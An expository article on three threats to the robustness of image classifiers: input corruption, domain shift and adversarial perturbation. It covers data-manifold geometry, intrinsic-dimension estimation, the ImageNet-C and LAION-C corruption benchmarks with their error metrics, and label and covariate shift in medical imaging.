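# Input corruption, domain shift and adversarial perturbation: three threats to the robustness of deep neural networks

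## Classifiers, training data and the data manifold

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs differ from the examples it learned from. Deep neural networks, functions with a very large number of parameters tuned on examples, often lack it. A network that classifies test photographs almost without error can fail on others that a person would find no harder. Most robustness research concerns image classification, where alterations are easy to control and people usually agree on the right label.

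A network may correctly label a clear photograph of a stop sign, then receive a version speckled with random noise because of a poor sensor or low light. This is *input corruption*, a degradation such as noise, blur or compression that leaves the correct label unchanged and was not chosen to affect the network. *Domain shift* is a change in the source of the inputs, for example to equally sharp photographs of streets in another country. The new inputs are valid but differ from the training ones. Stop signs may look different there, and *TSCLIP* (2024), a study of sign recognition across ten countries or regions, shows examples from China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia with lettering in local languages. Someone could also use the network itself to compute a change to every pixel of the original photograph, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network label the sign "no parking".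 This is an *adversarial perturbation*. The term *distribution shift* covers input corruption and domain shift, but not adversarial perturbations.

These definitions classify changes by their cause. *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* (Levi, Bloch and colleagues, 2022) instead separates the three geometrically, by how each moves an image relative to the set on which the training images lie. Stating this proposal exactly requires some mathematical setup.

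### What a classifier computes

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Each image is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with 3,072 axes. The number of axes is the *ambient dimension*. A classifier is a function that takes such a point $x$ and returns a probability for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. The *decision boundary* is the set of points where the answer switches from one class to another.

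Training requires a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. With two classes, the label $y$ can be $+1$ or $-1$, and the network can return a single score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the predicted class. A common choice of loss is then the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$. For a score of 3, the loss is about 0.05 if the true label is $+1$ and about 3.05 if it is $-1$. Training computes how the average loss over the examples would change with each parameter, moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

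The loss can also be differentiated with respect to the image, with the parameters held fixed. The result is the *input gradient*, which consists of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one colour value rises. Adding a small perturbation $\delta$ to the image changes the loss by roughly the dot product of $\delta$ with this gradient. If $\delta$ is random noise, it is unrelated to the gradient and its contributions to the dot product mostly cancel, but an attacker chooses $\delta$ so that they add up.

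The examples come from a *training distribution*, which gives the probability that the collection process (particular cameras, streets and years) produces each possible pair of image and label. *Clean accuracy* is the share of correct answers on fresh, unaltered images from this distribution. High clean accuracy guarantees little about accuracy on other kinds of images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10. Attacks that changed no colour value by more than 8/255 of its range reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

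### The data manifold

Almost no point in the 3,072-dimensional space looks like a photograph, and setting every colour value at random produces coloured static. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, cite this as one of two usual reasons for thinking that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional set. The other is that slightly adjusting a photograph's contrast or brightness produces another photograph close to it. As further evidence, they note that networks learn to separate classes from a few hundred or a few thousand images per class, although in theory the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the set on which the classes lie. They tested the effect of dimension using artificial dog pictures with a controlled number of free variables. Networks needed more examples as that number rose from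 16 to 128, while enlarging the pictures made almost no difference. Pope and colleagues still call the hypothesis that natural images lie near a low-dimensional set controversial.

Mathematicians call such a set a *manifold*. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines a manifold as a smooth object that generalises curves and surfaces. Near any of its points, $d$ coordinates are enough to describe it, even though the space around it has many more. The number $d$ is the *intrinsic dimension*. One of the survey's test cases consists of 698 greyscale pictures of a sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels, so the ambient dimension is 4,096. But the camera position varied in only two ways and the lighting in one, so researchers generally take the intrinsic dimension to be 3.

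Each of these pictures has three independent *tangent*, or on-manifold, directions, which are the patterns of pixel changes produced by nudging the camera sideways, nudging it up, or turning the light. The other 4,093 directions, at right angles to those three, are *normal*, or off-manifold. Brightening only one pixel on the cheek is an almost entirely off-manifold change, since no movement of the camera or light would produce it. Every small change to an image splits uniquely into a tangent part and a normal part.

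A manifold generally curves, so a long straight step in a tangent direction leaves it. A large change that stays on the manifold has to follow its curves.

### How many dimensions real images have

The intrinsic dimension of the CIFAR-10 photographs has to be estimated statistically, because their underlying factors of variation are unknown. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) applied three methods to CIFAR-10 and to MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits.

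| Estimation method | MNIST (784 coordinates) | CIFAR-10 (3,072 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|
| Local principal component analysis | 38 | 9 |
| Maximum likelihood, 5 neighbours | 13.36 | 27.66 |
| Two nearest neighbours | 14.90 | 31.65 |

The estimates range from about 13 to 38 dimensions for the digits and from 9 to 32 for the photographs. Local principal component analysis gives the digits more dimensions than the photographs, while the other two methods give the photographs more.

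Local principal component analysis takes the images closest to a given one and counts the directions in which they vary substantially. The other two methods use only distances. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it; on a surface it quadruples them; in $d$ dimensions the factor is $2^d$. Neighbours in high dimensions therefore crowd together at nearly equal distances. If $T_j$ is the distance from an image to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the maximum likelihood estimate from $k$ neighbours is

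$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1},$$

which one then averages over the images. With $k=2$, a second neighbour 5% further away than the first gives about 20 dimensions, and one 10% further away gives about 10. So a great deal hangs on small differences in distance.

The estimates vary partly because they depend on the number of neighbours used. Pope and colleagues got 13 dimensions for CIFAR-10 with three neighbours and 26 with twenty. Noise also raises estimates because it spreads the points in every direction. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tried the two-neighbour method on 500 noisy points from spheres of known dimension and got answers 2 to 18 times too high. A wider neighbourhood would reduce the effect of noise, but on a curved manifold it would no longer be flat, as most of the methods assume. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux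 call this the noise-curvature dilemma. Their eight estimates range from 8 to 85 for the digit 1, and from 3.5 to 26 for the sculpted face, where the answer should be 3.

With too few examples, the error goes the other way, and distance-based estimates are too low when the true dimension is high. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the shortfall grows drastically as the dimension rises. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, built artificial images with exactly 100 free variables, and maximum likelihood estimated only 34 to 40. Their own method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Close to the manifold, the correction that removes the noise points straight back at it, in a normal direction, so they count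 the independent corrections and subtract that number from the ambient dimension. This gave 98 to 100 on the artificial images. On MNIST, it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, each the highest value over the images they sampled.

The figure of 13 for MNIST is therefore probably too low, perhaps by a lot. But even the estimate of 152 is less than a fifth of the ambient dimension, 784. The gap between intrinsic and ambient dimension also widens with resolution. Haldar and colleagues compared photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The ambient dimension grew 25-fold from the smallest size to the largest, but the two-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension moved only from 28.93 to 31.27.

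The manifold is an idealisation, because real images lie near such a set and not exactly on it. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) acknowledges this before proving its theorems for the exact case. The data have a certain thickness, and below that scale "off the manifold" means little. The set may also consist of disconnected pieces. A handwritten 2 can change smoothly into any other 2, but to become an 8 it must pass through shapes that are neither. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) compared a set of image generators, one trained on each class, with a single generator that had the same computing budget. The separate generators produced better images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as expected if the classes lie on disconnected pieces, but worse images on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class. Estimated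 dimension also varied between classes in most of the datasets they examined. Noise may account for some variation of this kind. *3L-D* (2026), which introduces a set of photographs taken at several light levels, attributes the differences in dimension between the levels to noise and finds no sign of separate manifolds.

### The three kinds of change as directions

Levi and colleagues propose distinguishing the three threats by how they move an input relative to the data manifold. Corruption adds a noise vector that is "unbiased with regards to the data manifold", meaning that it favours no direction relative to the manifold. Domain shift is a large displacement that stays on the manifold. An adversarial attack searches for the shortest path to a decision boundary, and it usually leaves the manifold because the training data constrain the network's behaviour least in off-manifold directions.

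They illustrate this with a surface carrying coloured points, each representing an image and its label. Black points are training examples, and blue points are ordinary test examples, which the network handles by interpolating between black ones. Red spheres mark corrupted inputs. A green arrow leading to green points elsewhere on the surface represents domain shift. A grey arrow represents the attack, which climbs the gradient of the network's output to the closest decision boundary. Because each point includes a label, the surface is strictly a manifold of image-label pairs, whereas the accompanying text describes a manifold of images. The difference matters in one case, when an attack turns a 3 into a genuine 8 but keeps the label "3". The result leaves the manifold of pairs but stays on the manifold of images. Haldar and colleagues use the manifold of images, and most of the debate is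 about that manifold.

Malinin and Gales (2018) presented this view before the 2022 paper, in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. They placed other collections of natural photographs on the same manifold as CIFAR-10 but outside its domain, and argued that a small adversarial distortion will probably take an image off the manifold. They also allowed for attacks that stay on the manifold, and thought these unavoidable for any classifier that makes any mistakes on natural images.

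Levi and colleagues offer the classification as background to a training method, and it is best read as a set of claims that could be false. Defining the threats by their origin doesn't determine where the resulting inputs lie relative to the data manifold. Fog on a lens degrades a picture, but the result may also be an ordinary picture of a foggy day. A hospital's new scanner is a new source of valid images, but it may also add its own noise. An attacker looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and whether that change moves the input off the manifold has to be measured.

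### A flat model with 3,072 coordinates

A much simplified case makes these claims calculable. Let the ambient dimension be 3,072, as for CIFAR-10, and let all the data lie on a flat subspace of 30 dimensions through the origin, 30 being close to the higher of the estimates in the table. Let $M$ be a matrix with 3,072 rows and 30 columns, the columns being perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. Every data point then has the form $x = Ms$, where $s$ is a list of 30 numbers. Because the subspace is flat, the tangent directions are the same everywhere and a long step along one of them stays on the manifold. Any change $\delta$ splits into

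$$\delta_{\text{on}} = MM^{\top}\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \delta_{\text{off}} = \delta - MM^{\top}\delta,$$

and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of $\delta$. There are 30 on-manifold directions and 3,042 off-manifold ones, a ratio of about 1 to 101.

The model has no curvature, no noise in the data and no separate pieces. Haldar and colleagues prove their theorems for a fuller version, in which the data form several clusters, each shifted by its own random vector, and the classifier is a two-layer network.

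Here the classifier is only a linear score, $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, whose sign gives the class. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is the weight vector $w$, the same at every point, and $w$ splits into $w_{\text{on}}$ and $w_{\text{off}}$ just as $\delta$ does. A change $\delta$ moves the score by

$$w\cdot\delta = w_{\text{on}}\cdot\delta_{\text{on}} + w_{\text{off}}\cdot\delta_{\text{off}}.$$

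The decision boundary is the hyperplane where $f(x)=0$. Its distance from a point $x$ is $|f(x)|/\|w\|$, and the shortest path to it is parallel to $w$. An attacker who has to stay on the manifold can move only along $w_{\text{on}}$, so the distance becomes $|f(x)|/\|w_{\text{on}}\|$. If the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of $w$ are equally long, this path is about 41% longer than the shortest one.

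## Input corruption: definition, geometry and measurement

A classifier may cope well with fog and badly with noise, so a single kind of degradation doesn't say much about it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness over a whole set of degradations. Let $C$ be a set of functions that each turn an image into a degraded version of it, with probabilities that approximate how often each degradation occurs in the world. The corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ is then

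$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right],$$

where $D$ is the distribution that supplied the training examples. This is the classifier's average accuracy on corrupted images. Nothing in $C$ depends on $f$. Corruption robustness is therefore an average over changes chosen without reference to the model, whereas adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst change, within a size limit, for that particular model.

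*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that the training distribution contains none of the corruptions in $C$. That condition usually fails for networks trained on images from the web.

### The length and direction of random noise

In the flat model, an image has 3,072 coordinates and the data lie on a 30-dimensional subspace. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and a poor sensor adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each coordinate. The squared length of the noise vector is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 0.01 each. This sum is about 30.7, so the length is about 5.5. A sum of so many independent terms varies little, so almost every draw has a length between 5.3 and 5.8.

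Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation in every coordinate is *isotropic*, meaning that it is equally likely to point in any direction. Its squared length along each of the 3,072 perpendicular directions is 0.01 on average. This adds up to 0.3 over the 30 on-manifold directions and 30.4 over the 3,042 off-manifold ones, so about 99% of the squared length lies off the manifold.

Isotropic noise fits Levi and colleagues' description of corruption as unbiased noise, but it is almost entirely off the manifold because almost all directions lead off it. Leaving the manifold therefore can't distinguish an attack from sensor noise, which complicates the geometric classification.

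The two differ in whether they are aimed at the decision boundary. Noise $\delta$ changes the linear score by $w\cdot\delta$, a Gaussian variable with standard deviation $0.1\,\|w\|$. The noise moves the image 5.5 units, but typically only about 0.1 units towards or away from the boundary. An image 0.1 from the boundary crosses it about 16% of the time, and an image 0.3 away about 0.1% of the time. A change of the same length aimed straight at the boundary would move the image 5.5 units towards it, 55 times as far as the noise typically does. That factor is the square root of the input dimension, so the advantage of aiming grows with the number of pixels. The calculation is only a guide for a real network, whose boundary may bend within 5.5 units of the image.

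### Blur, contrast loss and compression

Most corruptions are not isotropic. Blur, for example, replaces each colour value with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the change depends on the picture and is much larger at the edge of a roof than in a clear sky. Blur suppresses high-frequency detail (fine texture and sharp edges). *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) connects this with earlier evidence that networks that rely on texture are particularly sensitive to blur.

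Contrast loss is more constrained still. It pulls every colour value towards the image's mean $m$, and the change is

$$\delta = -(1-a)(x-m),$$

where $a$ is the fraction of contrast that remains. Each image has only one direction in which this can happen. If the colour values of an image have a standard deviation of 0.25, halving the contrast moves it by about 6.9, further than the noise above did, and yet the picture stays easy to read. Much of this movement may run along the manifold, since a photograph with a little less contrast is still a photograph. In the flat model, dimming every colour value by a factor $a$ turns $Ms$ into $M(as)$, which is exactly on the subspace.

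JPEG compression cuts an image into small blocks, expresses each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, usually most heavily for the fine patterns. The resulting change also depends on the picture.

"Unbiased noise" therefore describes only some corruptions. Even noise can depend on the image. Shot noise, which comes from light arriving in discrete photons, varies more where the picture is brighter. None of these corruptions is chosen to harm the network, and searching for the most damaging blur setting would be an attack. But a structured corruption can still do great harm. Random noise mostly cancels out in the dot product with the gradient, whereas blur removes fine detail from every image, and its effects don't cancel if the network depends on that detail.

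### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

The standard test of corruption robustness is ImageNet-C, which is built from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 types of corruption and applied each, at five levels of severity, to the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. ImageNet-C therefore has 75 degraded versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images.

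| Category | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic deformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Some types also vary between images at a fixed severity; each image gets its own fog cloud, for example. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise is also slightly compressed. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test types, since a network fitted to them would look more robust than it is. They supply four other types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) for researchers to tune their methods on.

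Fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change of brightness does, so the same error rate means different things for different corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the *corruption error* is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

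The mean over the 15 types is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction.

In an invented example, a model's error rates on fog at the five severities are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and the reference model's are 70, 80, 85, 90 and 95%. The sums are 250 and 420, so the corruption error is 250/420, or 59.5%.

A model can get a low mCE just by being accurate in general, even if corruption costs it a great deal. The *relative* corruption error therefore subtracts each model's clean error at every severity:

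$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

If the clean errors in the invented case are 20% for the model and 45% for the reference, the sums fall to 150 and 195, and the relative corruption error is 76.9%. The model still does better than the reference, but by a smaller margin.

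### Scores from 2019 to 2026

Hendrycks and Dietterich used these measures to compare networks from the preceding years, all trained on clean images. The table gives some of their results in per cent.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
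| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error nearly halved and mCE fell by about a quarter, but relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress on corrupted images came mostly from better overall accuracy, and that robustness had barely changed. Some later designs in the study, which combine more features across layers, did lower relative mCE, and their larger versions lowered it further.

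The relative measure somewhat penalises accurate models, however. Error rates cannot exceed 100%, so AlexNet's can rise by at most 56.5 percentage points, but ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. If a corruption made both networks misclassify every image, ResNet-50 would have a relative corruption error of about 135%, even though the two performed equally badly. A value of 105% is therefore weak evidence that ResNet-50 was more fragile than AlexNet.

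The 2019 finding no longer describes the best networks. Wang and colleagues tested BEiTv2-L, a transformer first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and measured an mCE of 28.6% and a relative mCE of 29.7%. In *DINOv3* (2025), Meta reports an mCE of 19.6% for its image network of the same name. The network has about seven billion parameters and learned from unlabeled images; only the linear classifier on top of it was trained with ImageNet's labels. In the same comparison, Meta's Perception Encoder scored 22.7%, the earlier DINOv2 24.1% and Google's SigLIP 2 30.0%. These networks were given larger images than older tests usually used, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2019.

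More parameters and more data don't reliably produce such results. Wang and colleagues found that mCE fell steadily with size up to about 100 million parameters, but very little beyond that. BiT-152, which has over 900 million parameters and had the same large-scale pre-training, had an mCE of 58.9%. A network with 26 million parameters, trained to imitate a BiT-152, scored 52.8%.

Training on web images doesn't guarantee a high score either. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% on ImageNet-C for a version of CLIP, a network trained to match web images with their captions, with a range from 13.0% under Gaussian noise to 55.0% under changed brightness. Small networks show a similar spread on other corruptions. *Later Is Better* (2026) used ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten corruption types that other researchers chose to be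 as unlike those of ImageNet-C as possible. At the highest severity, a small transformer that discarded some of its image information to save computation classified 69.4% of images correctly under one kind of smooth noise and 18.7% under a pattern of dark sparkles.

### Overlap, the reference model and severity

Such a spread raises the question of which corruptions belong in the average. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) tests whether different types measure different things. Its method starts with three identical untrained networks. One trains on clean images only, and the other two train on a half-and-half mixture of clean images and images with one corruption, $c_1$ for network $m_1$ and $c_2$ for network $m_2$. Let $R$ be a network's accuracy on a corruption divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap between the two corruptions is

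$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\},$$

where the superscript "clean" marks the network trained on clean images. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the right one. If training on blur itself raises $R$ for blur from 0.4 to 0.8, and training on noise raises it to 0.6, the fraction is one half. Identical corruptions have an overlap of 1.

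The three noise types in ImageNet-C overlapped strongly, and the types that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped to a lesser degree. Noise, blur and pixelation make up eight of the fifteen types, so an average over all fifteen counts an improvement on this one weakness many times. Four robustness methods lowered the average corruption error by 10 to 22 points on those eight types, but by only 5 to 10 points on the other seven.

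The same study also found that two simple corruptions, a uniform border around the image and a uniform square covering part of it, overlapped with nothing in ImageNet-C. Three of the four robustness methods made a ResNet-50 worse on both. DeepAugment, which had the lowest error on the ImageNet-C types, raised the corruption error for the square from 63% to 72%. A low mCE is therefore evidence of robustness to the fifteen types and similar ones, but much weaker evidence of robustness to corruption in general. Researchers have responded by testing on more datasets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for instance, evaluates its training method on eight corrupted datasets, including ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC, which adds 12 corruptions that account for scene depth.

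Dividing by AlexNet's errors is another choice that affects the result, because corruptions on which the reference model did well count for more. This can change which of two models scores better. Suppose model A has error rates of 30% under changed brightness and 70% under glass blur, and model B has 40% and 55%. With reference errors of 50% and 90%, A scores 68.9% and B scores 70.6%, so A is better. With a reference that is always wrong, the score is just the average error, which is 50% for A and 47.5% for B, so B is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, which is true if the aim is only to have a common scale. They also published the error for each corruption, which lets readers check whether a ranking depends on the reference. Wang and colleagues complain that many papers don't report mCE at all, which makes methods hard to compare,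 and they use AlexNet as the reference throughout their own tests.

At high severity, a corruption can violate the definition's assumption that the correct label survives. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. When it does, some of the measured error comes from missing information, and no classifier could avoid it. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually assume higher severity makes an image harder for every model, and that it remains unclear whether this holds for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words.

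### Training sets that already contain the corruptions

When ImageNet-C appeared, most networks tested on it had learned only from ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Many networks now learn from hundreds of millions of web images, including blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore come from training on similar distortions rather than from an ability to handle unfamiliar ones. Geometrically, the set on which the training data lie has grown to include blurred photographs.

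Li and colleagues built a replacement from six distortions that they considered too artificial to be common even on the web. They grouped ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, and used 273 photographs of each. Applying each distortion at five intensities gave 131,040 images. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table gives the percentage accuracy, averaged over intensities, of the best network and the best person on each distortion.

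| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Best network | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | small pictures of similar colour replace the tiles of a grid | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | short bent lines replace all local detail | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | segments and colour channels shift sideways | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | squares become alternately lighter and darker | 98.6 | 63.4 |
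| Geometric shapes | hundreds of shapes cover the image | 81.0 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | patches from other photographs cover the image | 53.4 | 35.7 |

The best network overall averaged 67.5%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, reached 54.1%, close to the best person's 55.2%. Hendrycks and Dietterich described the classifiers of 2019 as "decidedly subhuman" under corruption, but the best networks are no longer subhuman on this test. The networks beat people mainly on distortions that cover the object or change its lighting. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks use background details that people ignore. They also found that people and networks tend to fail on different images.

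To check that the pictures were still recognisable in principle, Li and colleagues retrained one large network on 336,000 other images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines. The retrained network still mostly failed on the stickers at the highest intensity, where they cover about 92% of the object.

The evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C is reasonable but indirect. Networks do worse on LAION-C, but this could also be because its distortions destroy more information. Stronger evidence comes from the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in a network's feature space. The distance from LAION's images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

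Whether ImageNet-C is obsolete depends on what the score is for. If the goal is to find out whether a car's camera system will work in fog, corruptions the network has seen before are the right test, and glitched or tiled pictures are of little use. Distortions like Li and colleagues' are needed to test how a network handles a degradation that nobody foresaw. The two benchmarks agree only moderately on which networks are best. Their rank correlation was 0.66 over 40 networks, all of which had at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C.

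### Synthetic and real degradation beyond classification

ImageNet-C simulates fog by laying a computer-generated texture over a photograph, whereas real fog thickens with distance. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that earlier synthetic benchmarks fail to capture how networks generalise to real changes. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) partly addresses this concern using two other tasks. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, and in object detection, it draws a labelled box around each object. The study covers 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors in 6,139 evaluations, some of which test attacks instead of corruptions. Among the segmentation models, performance under synthetic corruptions correlated strongly with performance on street scenes photographed in adverse conditions. This supports using synthetic corruptions to rank models for such conditions, but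 it doesn't show that synthetic and real conditions reduce performance by the same amount. The detection tests included no images of real adverse conditions for comparison.

The study's main score is each model's result on its worst corruption at a given severity. Redundant corruption types can't inflate this score as they can an average. It differs from an adversarial worst case because the same corruption is applied to the whole test set, without being adjusted to each image. However, one very hard corruption can determine a model's score. Nearly all the detectors failed under some of the depth-based motion blurs and fog, so their scores were uniformly low and separated them poorly, even though their results on most other corruptions were reasonable. The study reports that its findings stay the same when scores are averaged over corruptions instead.

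In both tasks, models that did better on clean images generally did better on corrupted ones, and transformer-based networks were more robust than most convolutional ones. The number of parameters had only a moderate effect. InternImage, the most robust segmentation model, still lost a significant part of its clean performance.

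## Domain shift: definition, geometry and measurement

A definition of domain shift has to compare two distributions, because the inputs are not paired the way each ImageNet-C image is paired with a clean original. When a hospital starts using a network trained on other hospitals' scans, none of its own scans is an altered copy of a training scan. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a function that gives the correct label for each input. The network is trained on data from the *source* domain and has to work in the *target* domain.

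Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, start from the joint distribution of images $X$ and labels $Y$, and count any difference between its training and test versions as a shift. The joint distribution factorises in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

Researchers classify shifts by which of these factors changes.

### Changes in images, label frequencies and labelling rules

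In *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y\mid X)$ does not, so the images differ but the rule for labelling them stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes this shift to differences in scanners, scanning protocols and patient populations. In an example from Castro and colleagues, a network learns to outline brain tumours from high-resolution scans of mostly older patients, and a clinic then uses it with an ordinary, weaker scanner on patients of other ages.

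Castro and colleagues distinguish a change of patients from a change of scanner by adding a variable $Z$ for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. New patients change $P(Z)$, and a new scanner changes $P(X\mid Z)$. On a weaker scanner, the same pattern of pixels may come from different anatomy, so the correct label for that pattern can change. Treating a new scanner as pure covariate shift is therefore an approximation.

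A network can perform poorly even when the labelling rule is unchanged, because it has learned the rule only for inputs like its training examples. Castro and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees its performance on variation missing from the training data.

In *label shift*, $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X\mid Y)$ does not. *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (2022) mentions that lung nodules are more common in polluted cities than in the countryside. Suppose that 10% of rural scans and 30% of urban ones show a nodule, and that a certain faint spot is four times as likely on a scan with a nodule as on one without. By Bayes' rule, a rural patient with the spot has a nodule with probability $0.4/(0.4+0.9)$, or 31%. For an urban patient, the probability is $1.2/(1.2+0.7)$, or 63%. For a scan with the spot, "no nodule" is therefore the best answer for a network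 trained in the countryside, but it is usually wrong in the city. If the new label frequencies are known, training can correct for the shift by weighting each example by the ratio of its label's new frequency to its old one. Here, rural scans with nodules would get a weight of 3 and the others about 0.78.

The labelling rule $P(Y\mid X)$ can also change directly, as when two hospitals label the same image differently. This is often called *concept shift*. Experts disagree about diagnoses and about where a structure ends, and *Machine Learning Techniques for MRI Data Processing at Expanding Scale* (2024) adds that even one person's annotations can drift over time.

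Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, found evidence of such differences in chest X-rays. They trained networks on four of the largest public collections, totalling over 200,000 X-rays, and tested each network on the other collections. The networks transferred well for some findings, such as an enlarged heart, and badly for others. The study also compared the labels in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health with other teams' labels for the same images. For pneumonia, the F1 score, which measures agreement on positive cases, was as low as 10%.

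Cohen and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a shift in the labels, not the images. Over half the findings transferred well while the rest gave very variable results, and they argue that this would not have happened if only the images had changed. This inference is weaker than the evidence from relabelling, since a different scanner could obscure some findings and leave others visible. But the relabelling shows that a network could reproduce one team's pneumonia labels perfectly and still do badly when judged against another team's. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for such a shift other than recalibrating the labels or relabelling some of the images.

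### Displacement along the manifold

Levi and colleagues describe domain shift as a large displacement along the manifold, but this description covers only some of these changes. Pure label shift moves no images, because the same images occur in new proportions. A new labelling rule doesn't move the images either, although it moves image-label pairs off the original manifold of pairs. The description fits covariate shift best, when the target contains images that were rare or absent in training.

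In the flat model, every image has the form $Ms$, and a domain is a distribution over the 30 coordinates in $s$. If these coordinates are centred on 0 in the source and on $s_0$ in the target, the average displacement is $Ms_0$, which lies on the subspace regardless of its length. This displacement changes the linear score by $w_{\text{on}}\cdot Ms_0$, so the off-manifold weights have no effect. A real network's decision boundary can bend, however, and without examples near $Ms_0$, the training data provide little information about how it should bend there. Training can therefore leave distant parts of the manifold unconstrained, as well as off-manifold directions.

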